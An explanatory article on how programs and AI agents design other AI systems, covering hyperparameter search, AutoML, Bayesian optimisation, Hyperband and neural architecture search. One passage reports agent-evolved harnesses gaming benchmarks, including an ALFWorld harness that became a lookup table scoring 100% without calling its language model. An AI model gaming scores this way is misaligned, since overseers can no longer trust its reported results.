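# How far AI systems are used to design other AI systems

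## What does it mean for one AI system to design another?

Designing an AI system means making the choices that determine how it learns and acts. Some of these choices are mathematical, such as the method it uses to learn from data, and others are plain text, such as the instructions it works under. For a long time, engineers made nearly all of these choices by hand, largely by trial and error. In automated design, a second program makes some of them by proposing a version of the system, running it, measuring the result and proposing another.

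The program that does the designing can be simple. A few lines of code that choose another system's settings at random count as a designer in this sense, and so does a large language model that rewrites another system's source code. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a report on training a language model for such work, calls it "AI for AI" and lists training code, model architectures, algorithms, agent harnesses and hardware among the things that AI systems help to build.

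### The parts that somebody has to design

Most current AI systems are built around a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts those numbers using example data until the model's errors become small. The usual measure of error is called the loss.

Before training can start, somebody has to choose the algorithm, which is the general kind of learner, such as a decision tree or a neural network (layers of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to one another). A neural network also needs an architecture, meaning which layers it has and how they connect. The learning rule determines how the weights change after each batch of examples. The standard rule, gradient descent, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Somebody also has to set the hyperparameters, which training does not adjust.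 These include the size of that step (the learning rate) and the number of layers, so hyperparameters and architecture overlap. The training data must also be collected and filtered, and somebody has to write the code that runs the whole process.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text in response. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can act, observe the results and continue. The harness is the code and text that make this possible: prompts, tool definitions, memory, control flow and checks. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common shorthand "Agent = Model + Harness" and notes that usage varies. Some engineers use "harness" only for the code that calls the model and "scaffold" for the instructions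 and tool descriptions, while *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the two words as synonyms for everything around the model. The broad sense suits automated design better, since a program can edit any part of the harness without changing the model's weights.

A skill is a smaller package inside the harness. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for PDF documents, which is a folder containing a main instruction file, a second file on filling in forms, and a script that extracts the form fields. The agent at first sees only the skill's name and description, and loads the rest when a task requires it.

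A designer needs a test to compare two versions of any of these parts, such as a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tasks are reported bugs in popular Python projects, and a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a benchmark score is an estimate that depends partly on chance.

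### The loop

Nearly every method of automated design has the same four components. The search space is the set of designs that the program may propose. The proposer produces candidates from it. The evaluator runs each candidate and returns a score, and a retention rule decides which candidates survive to the next round. As a formula, the aim is

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \in D} J(d)$$

where $D$ is the search space, $d$ is one design, and $J(d)$ is the score that the design would get on average over all the tasks it is meant for. "Arg max" means "the design at which the score is highest".

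Nobody can compute $J(d)$ exactly, because that would take every possible task. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, write out what programs compute in its place when they search over harnesses. The evaluator averages the score over a finite set of tasks,

$$S(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, d)$$

where $r(x_i, d)$ is the score of design $d$ on task $x_i$, and the program returns whichever evaluated candidate has the highest $S$. This falls short of the ideal in two ways. The program tries only a few members of $D$, and it ranks them by $S$ when the aim was $J$.

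Proposers differ in how much information they use from earlier rounds. Random sampling uses none. In the harness searches that Ding and colleagues study, the proposer is itself an agent and draws on a store of earlier versions, their scores and their traces (full records of what happened in each run). The language model in *Frontis-MA1* is told at each step to draft a new program, improve an old one, debug a broken one, or combine parts of earlier ones.

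When the thing under design is a model that still has to learn, the loop acquires a second level. Each candidate setting must go through training before anyone can score it. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, express this as one optimisation nested in another. In slightly simplified form:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\lambda)\big), \qquad w^*(\lambda) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, \lambda)$$

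The right-hand part is the inner loop. Given settings $\lambda$, training finds the weights $w$ with the lowest loss on the training data. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which picks the settings whose trained model has the lowest loss on separate validation data. This is the general formula with $\lambda$ as the design and the negative of the validation loss as its score.

The drawback is that every candidate requires a training run, which *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) identifies as the computational bottleneck. The inner problem is also rarely solved exactly in practice. Franceschi and colleagues replace the exact solution with a fixed number of gradient steps.

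The same mathematics covers meta-learning, in which a program learns across many tasks how to learn a new one. Both losses become sums over tasks, and all the tasks share one $\lambda$. In meta-learning the designer wants to keep $\lambda$ to help train future models, whereas in hyperparameter search $\lambda$ is only a means of getting the trained model.

### One turn of the loop, with numbers

Suppose a courier firm wants to predict delivery time from distance, using the rule "time = $w$ × distance". It uses two past trips for training (1 km in 2 minutes and 2 km in 6 minutes) and two others for validation (1 km in 3 minutes and 2 km in 4 minutes). Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty $\lambda w^2$ that discourages a large $w$. This is ridge regression, which Franceschi and colleagues also use as their example. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the hyperparameter, and for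 these data training gives $w = 14/(5+\lambda)$.

The proposer offers three values of $\lambda$. The evaluator trains a model with each and measures the squared error on both pairs of trips.

| $\lambda$ | Trained slope $w$ | Error on training trips | Error on validation trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 10.60 | 4.00 |

The retention rule keeps $\lambda = 2$. If the program chose by training error, it would keep $\lambda = 0$ on any data, because a penalty can only pull the slope away from the best fit to the training trips. The outer loop therefore needs separate data. On the next turn, the proposer tries a nearby value, $\lambda = 1$. The validation error falls to 0.89, so the rule replaces 2 with 1.

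An agent's design can go through the same cycle without any training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps submitting untested repairs. The agent finds this habit in its own record, proposes a new prompt line requiring tests before submission, tries the new prompt on other coding tasks, and keeps the line if the results are better. Here the inner loop is the agent doing its tasks, and the weights of its base model (the trained language model inside the agent) don't change.

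### Why the winning score is usually too high

If the courier firm lets the search continue, it ends near $\lambda = 1.36$, with a slope of 2.2 and a validation error of 0.80. Fitting a line to the two validation trips alone would give the same slope. The program never trained on those trips, but it still fitted them by repeatedly using them to choose $\lambda$.

A search for better designs can overfit to the data used to select among them, so careful studies divide their data three ways. Training data determine the weights, validation data determine which design is chosen, and held-out data are used only to test whether the gain carries over. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the repeated use of validation data among the standard limitations of hyperparameter search.

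Luck alone can make the best-scoring design look better than it is. Suppose a program scores 100 candidate designs on 20 tasks each, and every design has a 50% chance of solving any given task. If the scores vary independently, there is about an 88% chance that at least one design gets 15 or more right. The program, which keeps the top score, would then report a success rate of at least 75% for a design whose true rate is 50%. This overstatement tends to grow as more candidates are tested and shrink as each is scored on more tasks.

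In experiments on prompts, gains shrink on new examples about as one would expect. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that chose prompts by their scores on 24 validation tasks. On 500 held-out tasks, which shared no topic with the search, the winning prompt raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain was smaller than the one on the 24 validation tasks, which the paper attributes to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) covers 17 optimisation runs that returned an edited prompt. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. In those runs the optimiser also took its feedback from the validation examples, so it could fit prompts to them as well as benefit from chance.

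A capable AI system designing another can find regularities that hold only in the benchmark. Ding and colleagues examined harnesses that agents had rewritten over many rounds for models whose weights stayed fixed. One run used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent must find and place objects. The harness for a small language model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100% on the search tasks. It had become a set of fixed rules with a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are, and it never called the language model.

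To see how common this is, Ding and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in each evolved harness, switched them off and measured how far the score fell. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, the shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average. The true share may be higher, because undetected shortcuts still count as real improvement. The figure also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Thirteen of the 21 settings came from ALFWorld and a mathematics benchmark where one answer option was correct unusually often. On SWE-bench Verified, they detected overfitting in only one of five settings. Overfitting on this scale seems to occur mainly on benchmarks with exploitable patterns, rather than equally across all automated design.

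The usual defence is to limit what the proposer can learn about the selection data. *VERSE* (2026), a method for evolving harnesses, uses three disjoint sets of tasks. After each round, its optimiser receives the validation accuracy and the identifiers of the tasks that the latest edit fixed or broke, but never the content of those tasks. The final result comes from tasks that the search never used. This helps against luck and memorisation, but much less if all three sets come from the same benchmark, because a shortcut that works on one set will probably work on the others. Ding and colleagues found that validation scores were not enough to prevent overfitting in their experiments.

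### Four questions for comparing methods

Published methods differ in so many details that some coarse grid is necessary. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, use nine dimensions. Four questions capture most of what matters for how far automation has gone:

1. What does the program search? It may be a handful of numbers, the wiring of a network, or any program that someone could write.
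2. Who proposes the candidates? This may be a sampling rule, an evolutionary algorithm that mutates and recombines earlier designs, or a language model.
3. Who scores them? The evaluator may be a validation loss, a suite of software tests, another language model acting as judge, or a person.
4. What do people still supply? Usually they supply the goal, the data or tasks, the limits of the search space and the computing budget.

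In the ALFWorld run, the program searched over harness code, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the edits, and the score was success on a set of household tasks. People supplied the tasks, the starting harness, the small model and the rule that the highest score wins. Claude did its part extremely well. The trouble came from what people supplied, because the tasks were regular enough for a lookup table to solve and the rule didn't require the harness to use the small model.

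People also differ in how closely they check the result. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by how improvements are validated: by a person who reviews each change, by an automatic signal with a person auditing the outcome, or without any person. Nearly all the papers fell into the second group. The sample contains only published work, so it gives little information about practice inside AI companies.

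A program can repeat this loop thousands of times without becoming any better at designing. Pu and colleagues use this point to distinguish automated machine learning (AutoML) from recursive self-improvement, a term with several competing definitions. In AutoML, programs choose algorithms and hyperparameters for a dataset, which revises the learner but leaves the program's own search rule as its designers wrote it. Recursive self-improvement also requires the system to revise the procedure that produces its improvements and to use the revised procedure afterwards. The coding agent that learned to run its tests has had one round of ordinary optimisation. It would be improving itself recursively only if it changed how it looks for such improvements and found better ones as a result.

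## How do programs choose algorithms and hyperparameters?

In the earliest work on automated design, programs only chose between existing algorithms. Several algorithms can do the same job, but each does well on different cases. In 1976, the computer scientist John Rice set out the standard form of this choice, called the algorithm selection problem. He proposed measuring features of each case and using a rule that maps those features to an algorithm.

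*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) applies this idea to the satisfiability problem (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. It started from seven existing solvers with very different strengths. Among randomly generated formulas that at least one of the seven could solve within 20 minutes, March_dl04 solved 85% and Eureka solved 40%. On formulas from industry, Eureka solved 84% and March_dl04 solved 42%.

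SATzilla begins by running one or two quick solvers for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy. It then computes up to 48 features, such as the number of variables and how far a one-second trial search gets. A separate model for each solver predicts the running time from these features, and SATzilla runs the solver with the shortest prediction:

$$A^*(x) = \arg\min_{A} \hat{t}_A\big(f(x)\big)$$

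Here $x$ is the formula, $f(x)$ its features and $\hat{t}_A$ the predicted running time of solver $A$. The models use ridge regression, as in the courier example, fitted to the logarithm of running times on past formulas. On a mixed collection, SATzilla took an average of 159 seconds of processor time, compared with 389 for the best single solver. It won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. People chose the features, which Xu and colleagues say generally requires a domain expert.

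### Grid search and random search

Choosing from seven solvers is easier than setting hyperparameters, where the options are practically endless. In grid search, the traditional method, an engineer picks a few values for each hyperparameter, and the program trains a model with every combination. Five values for each of six hyperparameters require 15,625 training runs. Random search instead draws each hyperparameter's value at random from its range, for as many trials as the budget allows.

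Random search usually beats grid search, and Bergstra and Bengio (2012) showed why in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. If only one of two hyperparameters affects the result, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of the one that matters, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different values. The gap widens as hyperparameters are added. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials over six hyperparameters, where a grid can test about two values of each and random search tests 60.

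An engineer who knew in advance which hyperparameters mattered could build a better grid. Bergstra and Bengio found that only a few mattered on most datasets, but which ones mattered varied even between datasets that looked similar.

There is also a simple guarantee. If 5% of the search space counts as good, the chance that at least one of 60 random trials lands there is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{60} \approx 0.95$$

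and this holds for any number of hyperparameters. The catch is that the best 5% of a large space may still be mediocre. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) models the good region as shrinking exponentially with the number of hyperparameters that matter. If each of them halves it, a 95% chance of success takes 95 trials with five such hyperparameters and about 3,070 with ten.

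Bergstra and Bengio also compared random search with experts who had combined manual tuning and grid search. The models were deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, with 32 hyperparameters. Random search matched the experts on four of seven datasets, beat them on one and did worse on two. In an earlier paper, *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues had already called random search unreliable for these networks and obtained better results with methods that learn from earlier trials.

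### Bayesian optimisation

Most of those methods are forms of Bayesian optimisation. When one trial takes hours, it makes sense to spend a few extra seconds of computing on deciding what to try next. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Train models at a few initial settings and record their validation errors.
2. Fit a surrogate model to these results. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts the error at any untested setting and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
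3. Use an acquisition function to score untested settings by how useful a trial there would be.
4. Run the trial with the highest acquisition score, add the result to the record and return to step 2.

Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, used a Gaussian process as the surrogate, which assumes that similar settings give similar errors. Their acquisition function was expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best error so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If the surrogate predicts error $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the best error so far is $c_{\min}$, then

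$$EI = \sigma\,[u\,\Phi(u) + \varphi(u)], \qquad u = \frac{c_{\min} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve.

Suppose the best error so far is 10%. The surrogate predicts an error of 9.5% for setting A, give or take 0.5 points, and 11% for setting B, give or take 3 points. The expected improvement is 0.54 points for A and 0.76 for B, so the program tries B next, even though B will probably turn out worse than the current best. There is little data near B, and a trial there has some chance of a large gain.

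Snoek and colleagues tested Bayesian optimisation on a model that sorts Wikipedia articles by topic. Earlier researchers had tuned this kind of model on a grid of 288 settings, at five to ten hours per setting. Bayesian optimisation found significantly better settings with a fraction of the runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it tuned nine hyperparameters of a neural network and reached a test error of 14.98%, compared with 18% for a human expert using the same network. The learning rate it chose was about one hundredth of the expert's.

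The CIFAR-10 result is less certain because Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, could not reproduce it even after Snoek's team sent them the winning settings. Their best error rate with the same architecture was 17.0%, which beats the expert by one point instead of three.

Another common surrogate is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). It splits past trials into a better group (the top 15%, say) and a worse group, and estimates how densely each group's trials are packed in different parts of the search space. It then draws many candidates and picks the one where the better group's density is highest relative to the worse group's. TPE can also handle hyperparameters that exist only under certain conditions. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) gives the example of a setting for a network's third layer, which does not apply if the network has only two layers.

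CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) works without a surrogate. It samples a batch of settings from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones and stretches it in the directions that led to improvement. All the settings in a batch can be tested at once, which suits a laboratory with many machines. The method handles continuous numbers well but is awkward to use for choices such as which algorithm to run.

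### Stopping bad candidates early

All these methods can waste computation on poor candidates, because they normally train each one to the end. An engineer watching the training curves would stop many candidates after a few minutes. Successive halving automates that decision. The program trains many random configurations briefly, discards the worst, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. Despite the name, it need not discard half each time. Starting with 81 configurations and keeping the best third at each round, or rung, gives the following schedule, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

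| Rung | Configurations | Epochs each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole schedule takes 405 epochs, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 configurations for 81 epochs each. If the surviving configurations resume from their saved weights instead of restarting at each rung, the total falls to 297.

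A good configuration may be dropped because it starts slowly. One with a low learning rate may look poor after one epoch and still be the best after 81. Nobody knows in advance how long a fair trial must be, so Hyperband, the method of Li and colleagues, runs several schedules (five in this example) that differ in how long they train configurations before the first cut. The schedule in the table cuts earliest. The others start with 27 configurations at 3 epochs, 9 at 9, 6 at 27, and 5 at the full 81. The last of these is ordinary random search. When Li and colleagues tuned a small network for reading handwritten digits, the schedule that starts with 27 configurations did best, and Hyperband came close to it without anyone having to guess which schedule to use.

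On three larger image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. Li and colleagues also included a deliberately crude baseline, random search with twice the budget. Only Hyperband and a Bayesian method that also stopped bad runs early beat this baseline on all three datasets. TPE and the standard version of that Bayesian method did not. At least on these networks, using less compute on each candidate helped more than choosing candidates cleverly.

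Hyperband keeps sampling at random however much data it has collected. *DEHB* (2021) notes that this can make it fall behind Bayesian optimisation in longer runs, and combines Hyperband's schedules with an evolutionary algorithm that builds new candidates from earlier ones that did well. *HyperMC* (2026) adapts Hyperband to training algorithms that draw many plausible sets of weights instead of settling on one.

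### Choosing the algorithm and its settings together

Rice's problem and hyperparameter tuning are usually the same problem in practice, since nobody can tell which algorithm is best for a dataset until each has reasonable settings. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, named the joint version the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH:

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(A^{(j)}_\lambda, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

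The program looks for the algorithm $A^{(j)}$ and the settings $\lambda$, from that algorithm's own range $\Lambda^{(j)}$, that give the lowest average loss over $k$ different splits of the same data into training and validation parts (cross-validation). Thornton and colleagues treated the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, which switches the others on or off, so that Bayesian optimisation can search algorithms and settings together.

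Thornton and colleagues' tool, Auto-WEKA, covered all 39 classification algorithms in WEKA, a free machine-learning package, along with its methods for discarding unhelpful columns of data, for a total of 786 hyperparameters. They compared it on 21 datasets with a random search over grids of settings, which had more than three times as much computing. Auto-WEKA did better on 20 of the 21 in cross-validation. On held-out test data, it did better on 15, tied on three and did worse on three.

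On the German Credit dataset, which has 700 training examples, Auto-WEKA overfitted to the data it used to choose a model. Its best variant had a cross-validation error of 19.6%, compared with 22.4% for the best algorithm with default settings, but its test error was higher, at 28.3% compared with 27.3%. Auto-WEKA did best on all 11 of the largest datasets, where the risk of overfitting is lower.

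Feurer, Klein and colleagues (2015) built auto-sklearn on the same formulation, with a smaller space of 110 hyperparameters and two additions. The first is a warm start. Auto-WEKA began every search from scratch, whereas auto-sklearn measures simple features of a new dataset, such as its number of rows and classes, finds the most similar datasets among 140 it has already worked on, and starts from the settings that did best there. This uses Rice's idea to begin a search instead of replacing it. The second addition is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several good models. A search normally keeps only one of the models it trains, so combining several makes the result less dependent on whichever model happened to score highest.

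### AutoML for tables since 2020

Later systems for tables of data rely more on ensembles and less on search. AutoGluon, which Erickson, Mueller and colleagues at Amazon introduced in 2020, trains a fixed selection of different models with sensible default settings. It then stacks them, feeding the predictions of one layer of models to the next as extra inputs. In *AMLB* (2024), Gijsbers and colleagues compared nine AutoML systems on 104 tasks, and AutoGluon had the best average rank. Much of the benefit of AutoML for tables therefore seems to come from combining decent models, which takes far less search than finding the single best one.

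TabPFN removes the search by doing all its meta-learning in advance. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained a neural network once, on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, the network reads the labelled and unlabelled rows together and outputs predictions in a single pass, without adjusting any weights. The developers reported that the 2025 version, which handles up to 10,000 rows, needed under three seconds of computing to outperform an ensemble of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, raised the limit to 50,000 rows.

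Those speed figures come from the developers, but *TabArena* (2025), a broader and continually updated benchmark, also found that pretrained models such as TabPFN excelled on smaller tabular datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, an older method that adds up many small decision trees, remained strong contenders overall. Ensembles that mixed different kinds of model did better than any one kind.

### How many researchers use these tools

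Machine-learning researchers were slow to adopt these methods. Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) surveyed authors of papers at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, two leading machine-learning conferences. Most authors of experimental papers had tuned their hyperparameters, but mainly by hand or with grids, and only a small minority had used Bayesian optimisation or a similar method. *Bilevel methods for image reconstruction* (2021), a review, also described manual search as probably the most common strategy, although this was an impression and not a measurement. Both sources predate the spread of language-model agents, so they are weak evidence about practice in 2026.

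Habit only partly explains why researchers tune by hand. Bergstra and Bengio pointed out that manual tuning needs no extra software and gives the researcher some feel for how the model behaves. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), who interviewed 20 practitioners about how they choose a tuning method, likewise found that some wanted to understand their models as well as improve them. A program that returns only the best settings doesn't provide that understanding. People are also efficient when they can run only a handful of trials, as *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* observes, and the largest models allow very few.

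### Settings for models too large to tune

One training run of a leading language model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, so even 60 random trials are impractical. Engineers instead search for good settings on small models and apply them to the large one. But the best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one, because each unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs. A training step changes the weights on those inputs in a coordinated way, so the same small change per weight adds up to a larger change in the unit's output.

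*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows how a program can search for hyperparameters on a narrow model and use the result on a wide one without searching again. The method, called maximal update parametrisation or μP, scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate with its width so that one training step changes the outputs by about the same amount at any width. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, the learning rate of the inner layers is inversely proportional to width. If 0.01 is best at width 256, those layers get 0.01/16, or 0.000625, at width 4,096.

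Researchers tuned the hyperparameters of a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the large training run. The theory behind this method covers transfer to wider networks, while the evidence for transfer to deeper networks or longer training comes from experiments. Settings that guard against overfitting do not transfer reliably.

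Developers can instead find the best settings at several small sizes and extend the trend to larger ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for its first large language models in 2024. Its fitted formula makes the best learning rate proportional to $C^{-0.125}$, where $C$ is the computing budget, so a run with 1,000 times more computing should use a learning rate about 0.42 times as high. For the same increase in computing, its formula for batch size, the number of examples used for each update, gives a batch nearly ten times as large. Developers extrapolate to avoid searching at full size, so they cannot use such a search to check the result.

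### What people still had to decide

Programs took over picking, running and comparing the trials, which had been the most repetitive part of the work. A person with no training in machine learning can now use them to get a strong model from a medium-sized table of data.

The user still has to supply the table, decide which column to predict and choose a measure of error that reflects what matters. Specialists supply the search space. Auto-WEKA could return any of a huge number of combinations, but only of algorithms that people had already written and added to WEKA. Likewise, a search can set a neural network's number of layers or learning rate, but it cannot produce a new kind of connection between layers unless the search space includes one. Architecture search begins with search spaces that include such connections.

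The search methods also have settings. TPE needs a cut-off between better and worse trials, and Hyperband needs a fraction of trials to keep at each rung. Thornton and colleagues left such settings at the inventors' defaults. They thought tuning them might bring small further gains, but it would have required another outer loop with separate data. Researchers have since begun testing language-model agents in place of these fixed rules for proposing trials, with mixed results against the older methods.

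## Can a search design a neural network's architecture?

Neural architecture search (NAS) is automated search over possible architectures for a neural network. Its three parts are the search space, the search strategy (the proposer) and performance estimation (the evaluator). As in hyperparameter search, performance estimation takes most of the computation, because the program normally has to train each candidate.

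Researchers had long used evolutionary algorithms to design neural networks. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) note in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* that the resulting image classifiers had remained worse than those people designed by hand.

### A network that writes networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to write out the description of another. Their main test was CIFAR-10, and the candidates were convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across an image. One turn of their loop goes as follows:

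1. A controller, which is a small network that produces a sequence item by item, outputs a design layer by layer. For each layer, it picks a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers that feed into it.
2. The program builds this network and trains it for 50 epochs on 45,000 images.
3. It measures accuracy on 5,000 validation images. The reward is the cube of the best accuracy in the last five epochs.
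4. It adjusts the controller's weights so that designs with high rewards become more likely.

The filter settings alone allow about $10^{27}$ different 15-layer networks. Ordinary gradient descent cannot handle step 4, because accuracy does not vary smoothly with a choice between a 3-pixel and a 5-pixel filter. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward. The controller's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

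$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_{k,t} \mid a_{k,1:t-1};\theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

where $R_k$ is the reward of the $k$-th network in a batch of $m$, $a_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th choice in its design, and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. A network that beats the average makes every choice in its design more likely, including the poor ones. The poor choices lose out only over thousands of networks, which is why the method needs so many.

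The program trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual hardware for training), one network on each GPU at a time. The best design had a test error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. A hand-designed network of a similar type had an error of 3.74%, although a version with a parameter-saving step that Zoph and Le did not use reached 3.46%. Some of the networks had skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers in between to a later one. When Zoph and Le removed all the skip connections from one of the networks the program had found, its error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%.

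People still did part of the work in Zoph and Le's search. They fixed the positions of the layers that shrink the image, increased the networks' depth on a schedule, and ran a grid search over the learning rate and other training settings for the best network found.

### How the cost fell

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) report in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* that the search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. (Their footnote mislabels the figure as GPU-hours.) They reduced the computation by searching for a small building block, called a cell, instead of a whole network. Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it. To design a cell, the controller repeats one step five times: it picks two available outputs, an operation for each from a list of 13, and a way to combine the results. It designs one cell that keeps the image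 size and one that halves it, so a network of any depth takes 50 choices.

This search ran on 500 faster GPUs for four days. Zoph and colleagues then stacked the winning cells into a larger network, NASNet, and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network, with 28% less computation. People chose how many cells to stack and how many filters to start with.

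Real and colleagues kept this search space and replaced the controller with evolution. Their program holds a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle, it draws 25 at random and copies the most accurate one with a small random change, such as a different operation or a rewired connection. It then trains the copy and removes the oldest network in the population. Removing the oldest instead of the worst prevents a network that did well by luck in one training run from staying indefinitely. After 20,000 networks, evolution matched reinforcement learning in accuracy and had reached that level faster. An enlarged version of the resulting network, AmoebaNet, set an ImageNet accuracy record of 83.9%, but the search took no less computing, using 450 GPUs for about a week.

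The large reduction in computation came from no longer training each candidate separately. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) observes that earlier methods made poor use of the weights they trained, since every candidate started from scratch. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, which puts all the candidates inside one large network. Each candidate is a set of paths through that network, and candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights. A new candidate can therefore use weights that already work fairly well. The ENAS search took less than 16 hours on one GPU.

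DARTS (differentiable architecture search), also from 2018, does without a controller. Instead of choosing one operation for a connection, the program runs all the candidate operations and mixes their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in O} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

Here $O$ is the set of candidate operations and each $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable number. If a convolution, a pooling operation and a skip connection have $\alpha$ values of 1, 0 and −1, their shares of the mixture are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The shares vary smoothly with the $\alpha$ values, so gradient descent can adjust them. In alternate steps, the program updates the weights using training data and the $\alpha$ values using validation data. This is the nested optimisation from hyperparameter search, with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$. At the end, the program keeps the strongest operations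 and trains the resulting network from scratch.

The network that DARTS returns thus differs from the mixture it optimised. Researchers later found that DARTS often filled cells with skip connections, and that the resulting networks performed poorly.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, collected the costs of most of these methods.

| Method | How it scores a candidate | Search cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 test error |
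|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Trains it for 50 epochs | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet | Trains a small version | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet | Trains a small version for 25 epochs | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Borrows shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Adjusts a mixture by gradient descent | 5 | 2.76% |

The compute figures are only roughly comparable because the hardware differed. The ENAS figure also covers a single run, while the DARTS figure covers four runs and choosing between them. The fall in error after 2016 is not due to architecture alone, because the later networks in the table were also trained with part of each image blanked out.

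### Random search catches up

NAS researchers had rarely tested their methods against a serious random search. On CIFAR-10, the ENAS team had evaluated only one random architecture, and the DARTS team had evaluated 24. Li and Talwalkar ran two stronger baselines in the DARTS search space. The first was random search with early stopping, a version of successive halving. It tried more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days, and the best one had an average error of 3.03%.

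The second baseline combined random search with shared weights. For each batch of training images, the program picks a random architecture and updates only the weights on its paths. It then scores thousands of random architectures with these weights and trains the best from scratch. The resulting network had an error of 2.85%, compared with 2.78% when Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS with about the same amount of computation. On a language task, the baseline did slightly better than DARTS in one run and slightly worse in another. Bender and colleagues had earlier shown that random search with well-trained shared weights can distinguish good architectures from poor ones.

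Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent NAS papers at leading conferences supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Scores from short training runs were unreliable too. In their rerun of DARTS, the best of four architectures after 100 epochs of training was the worst after 600.

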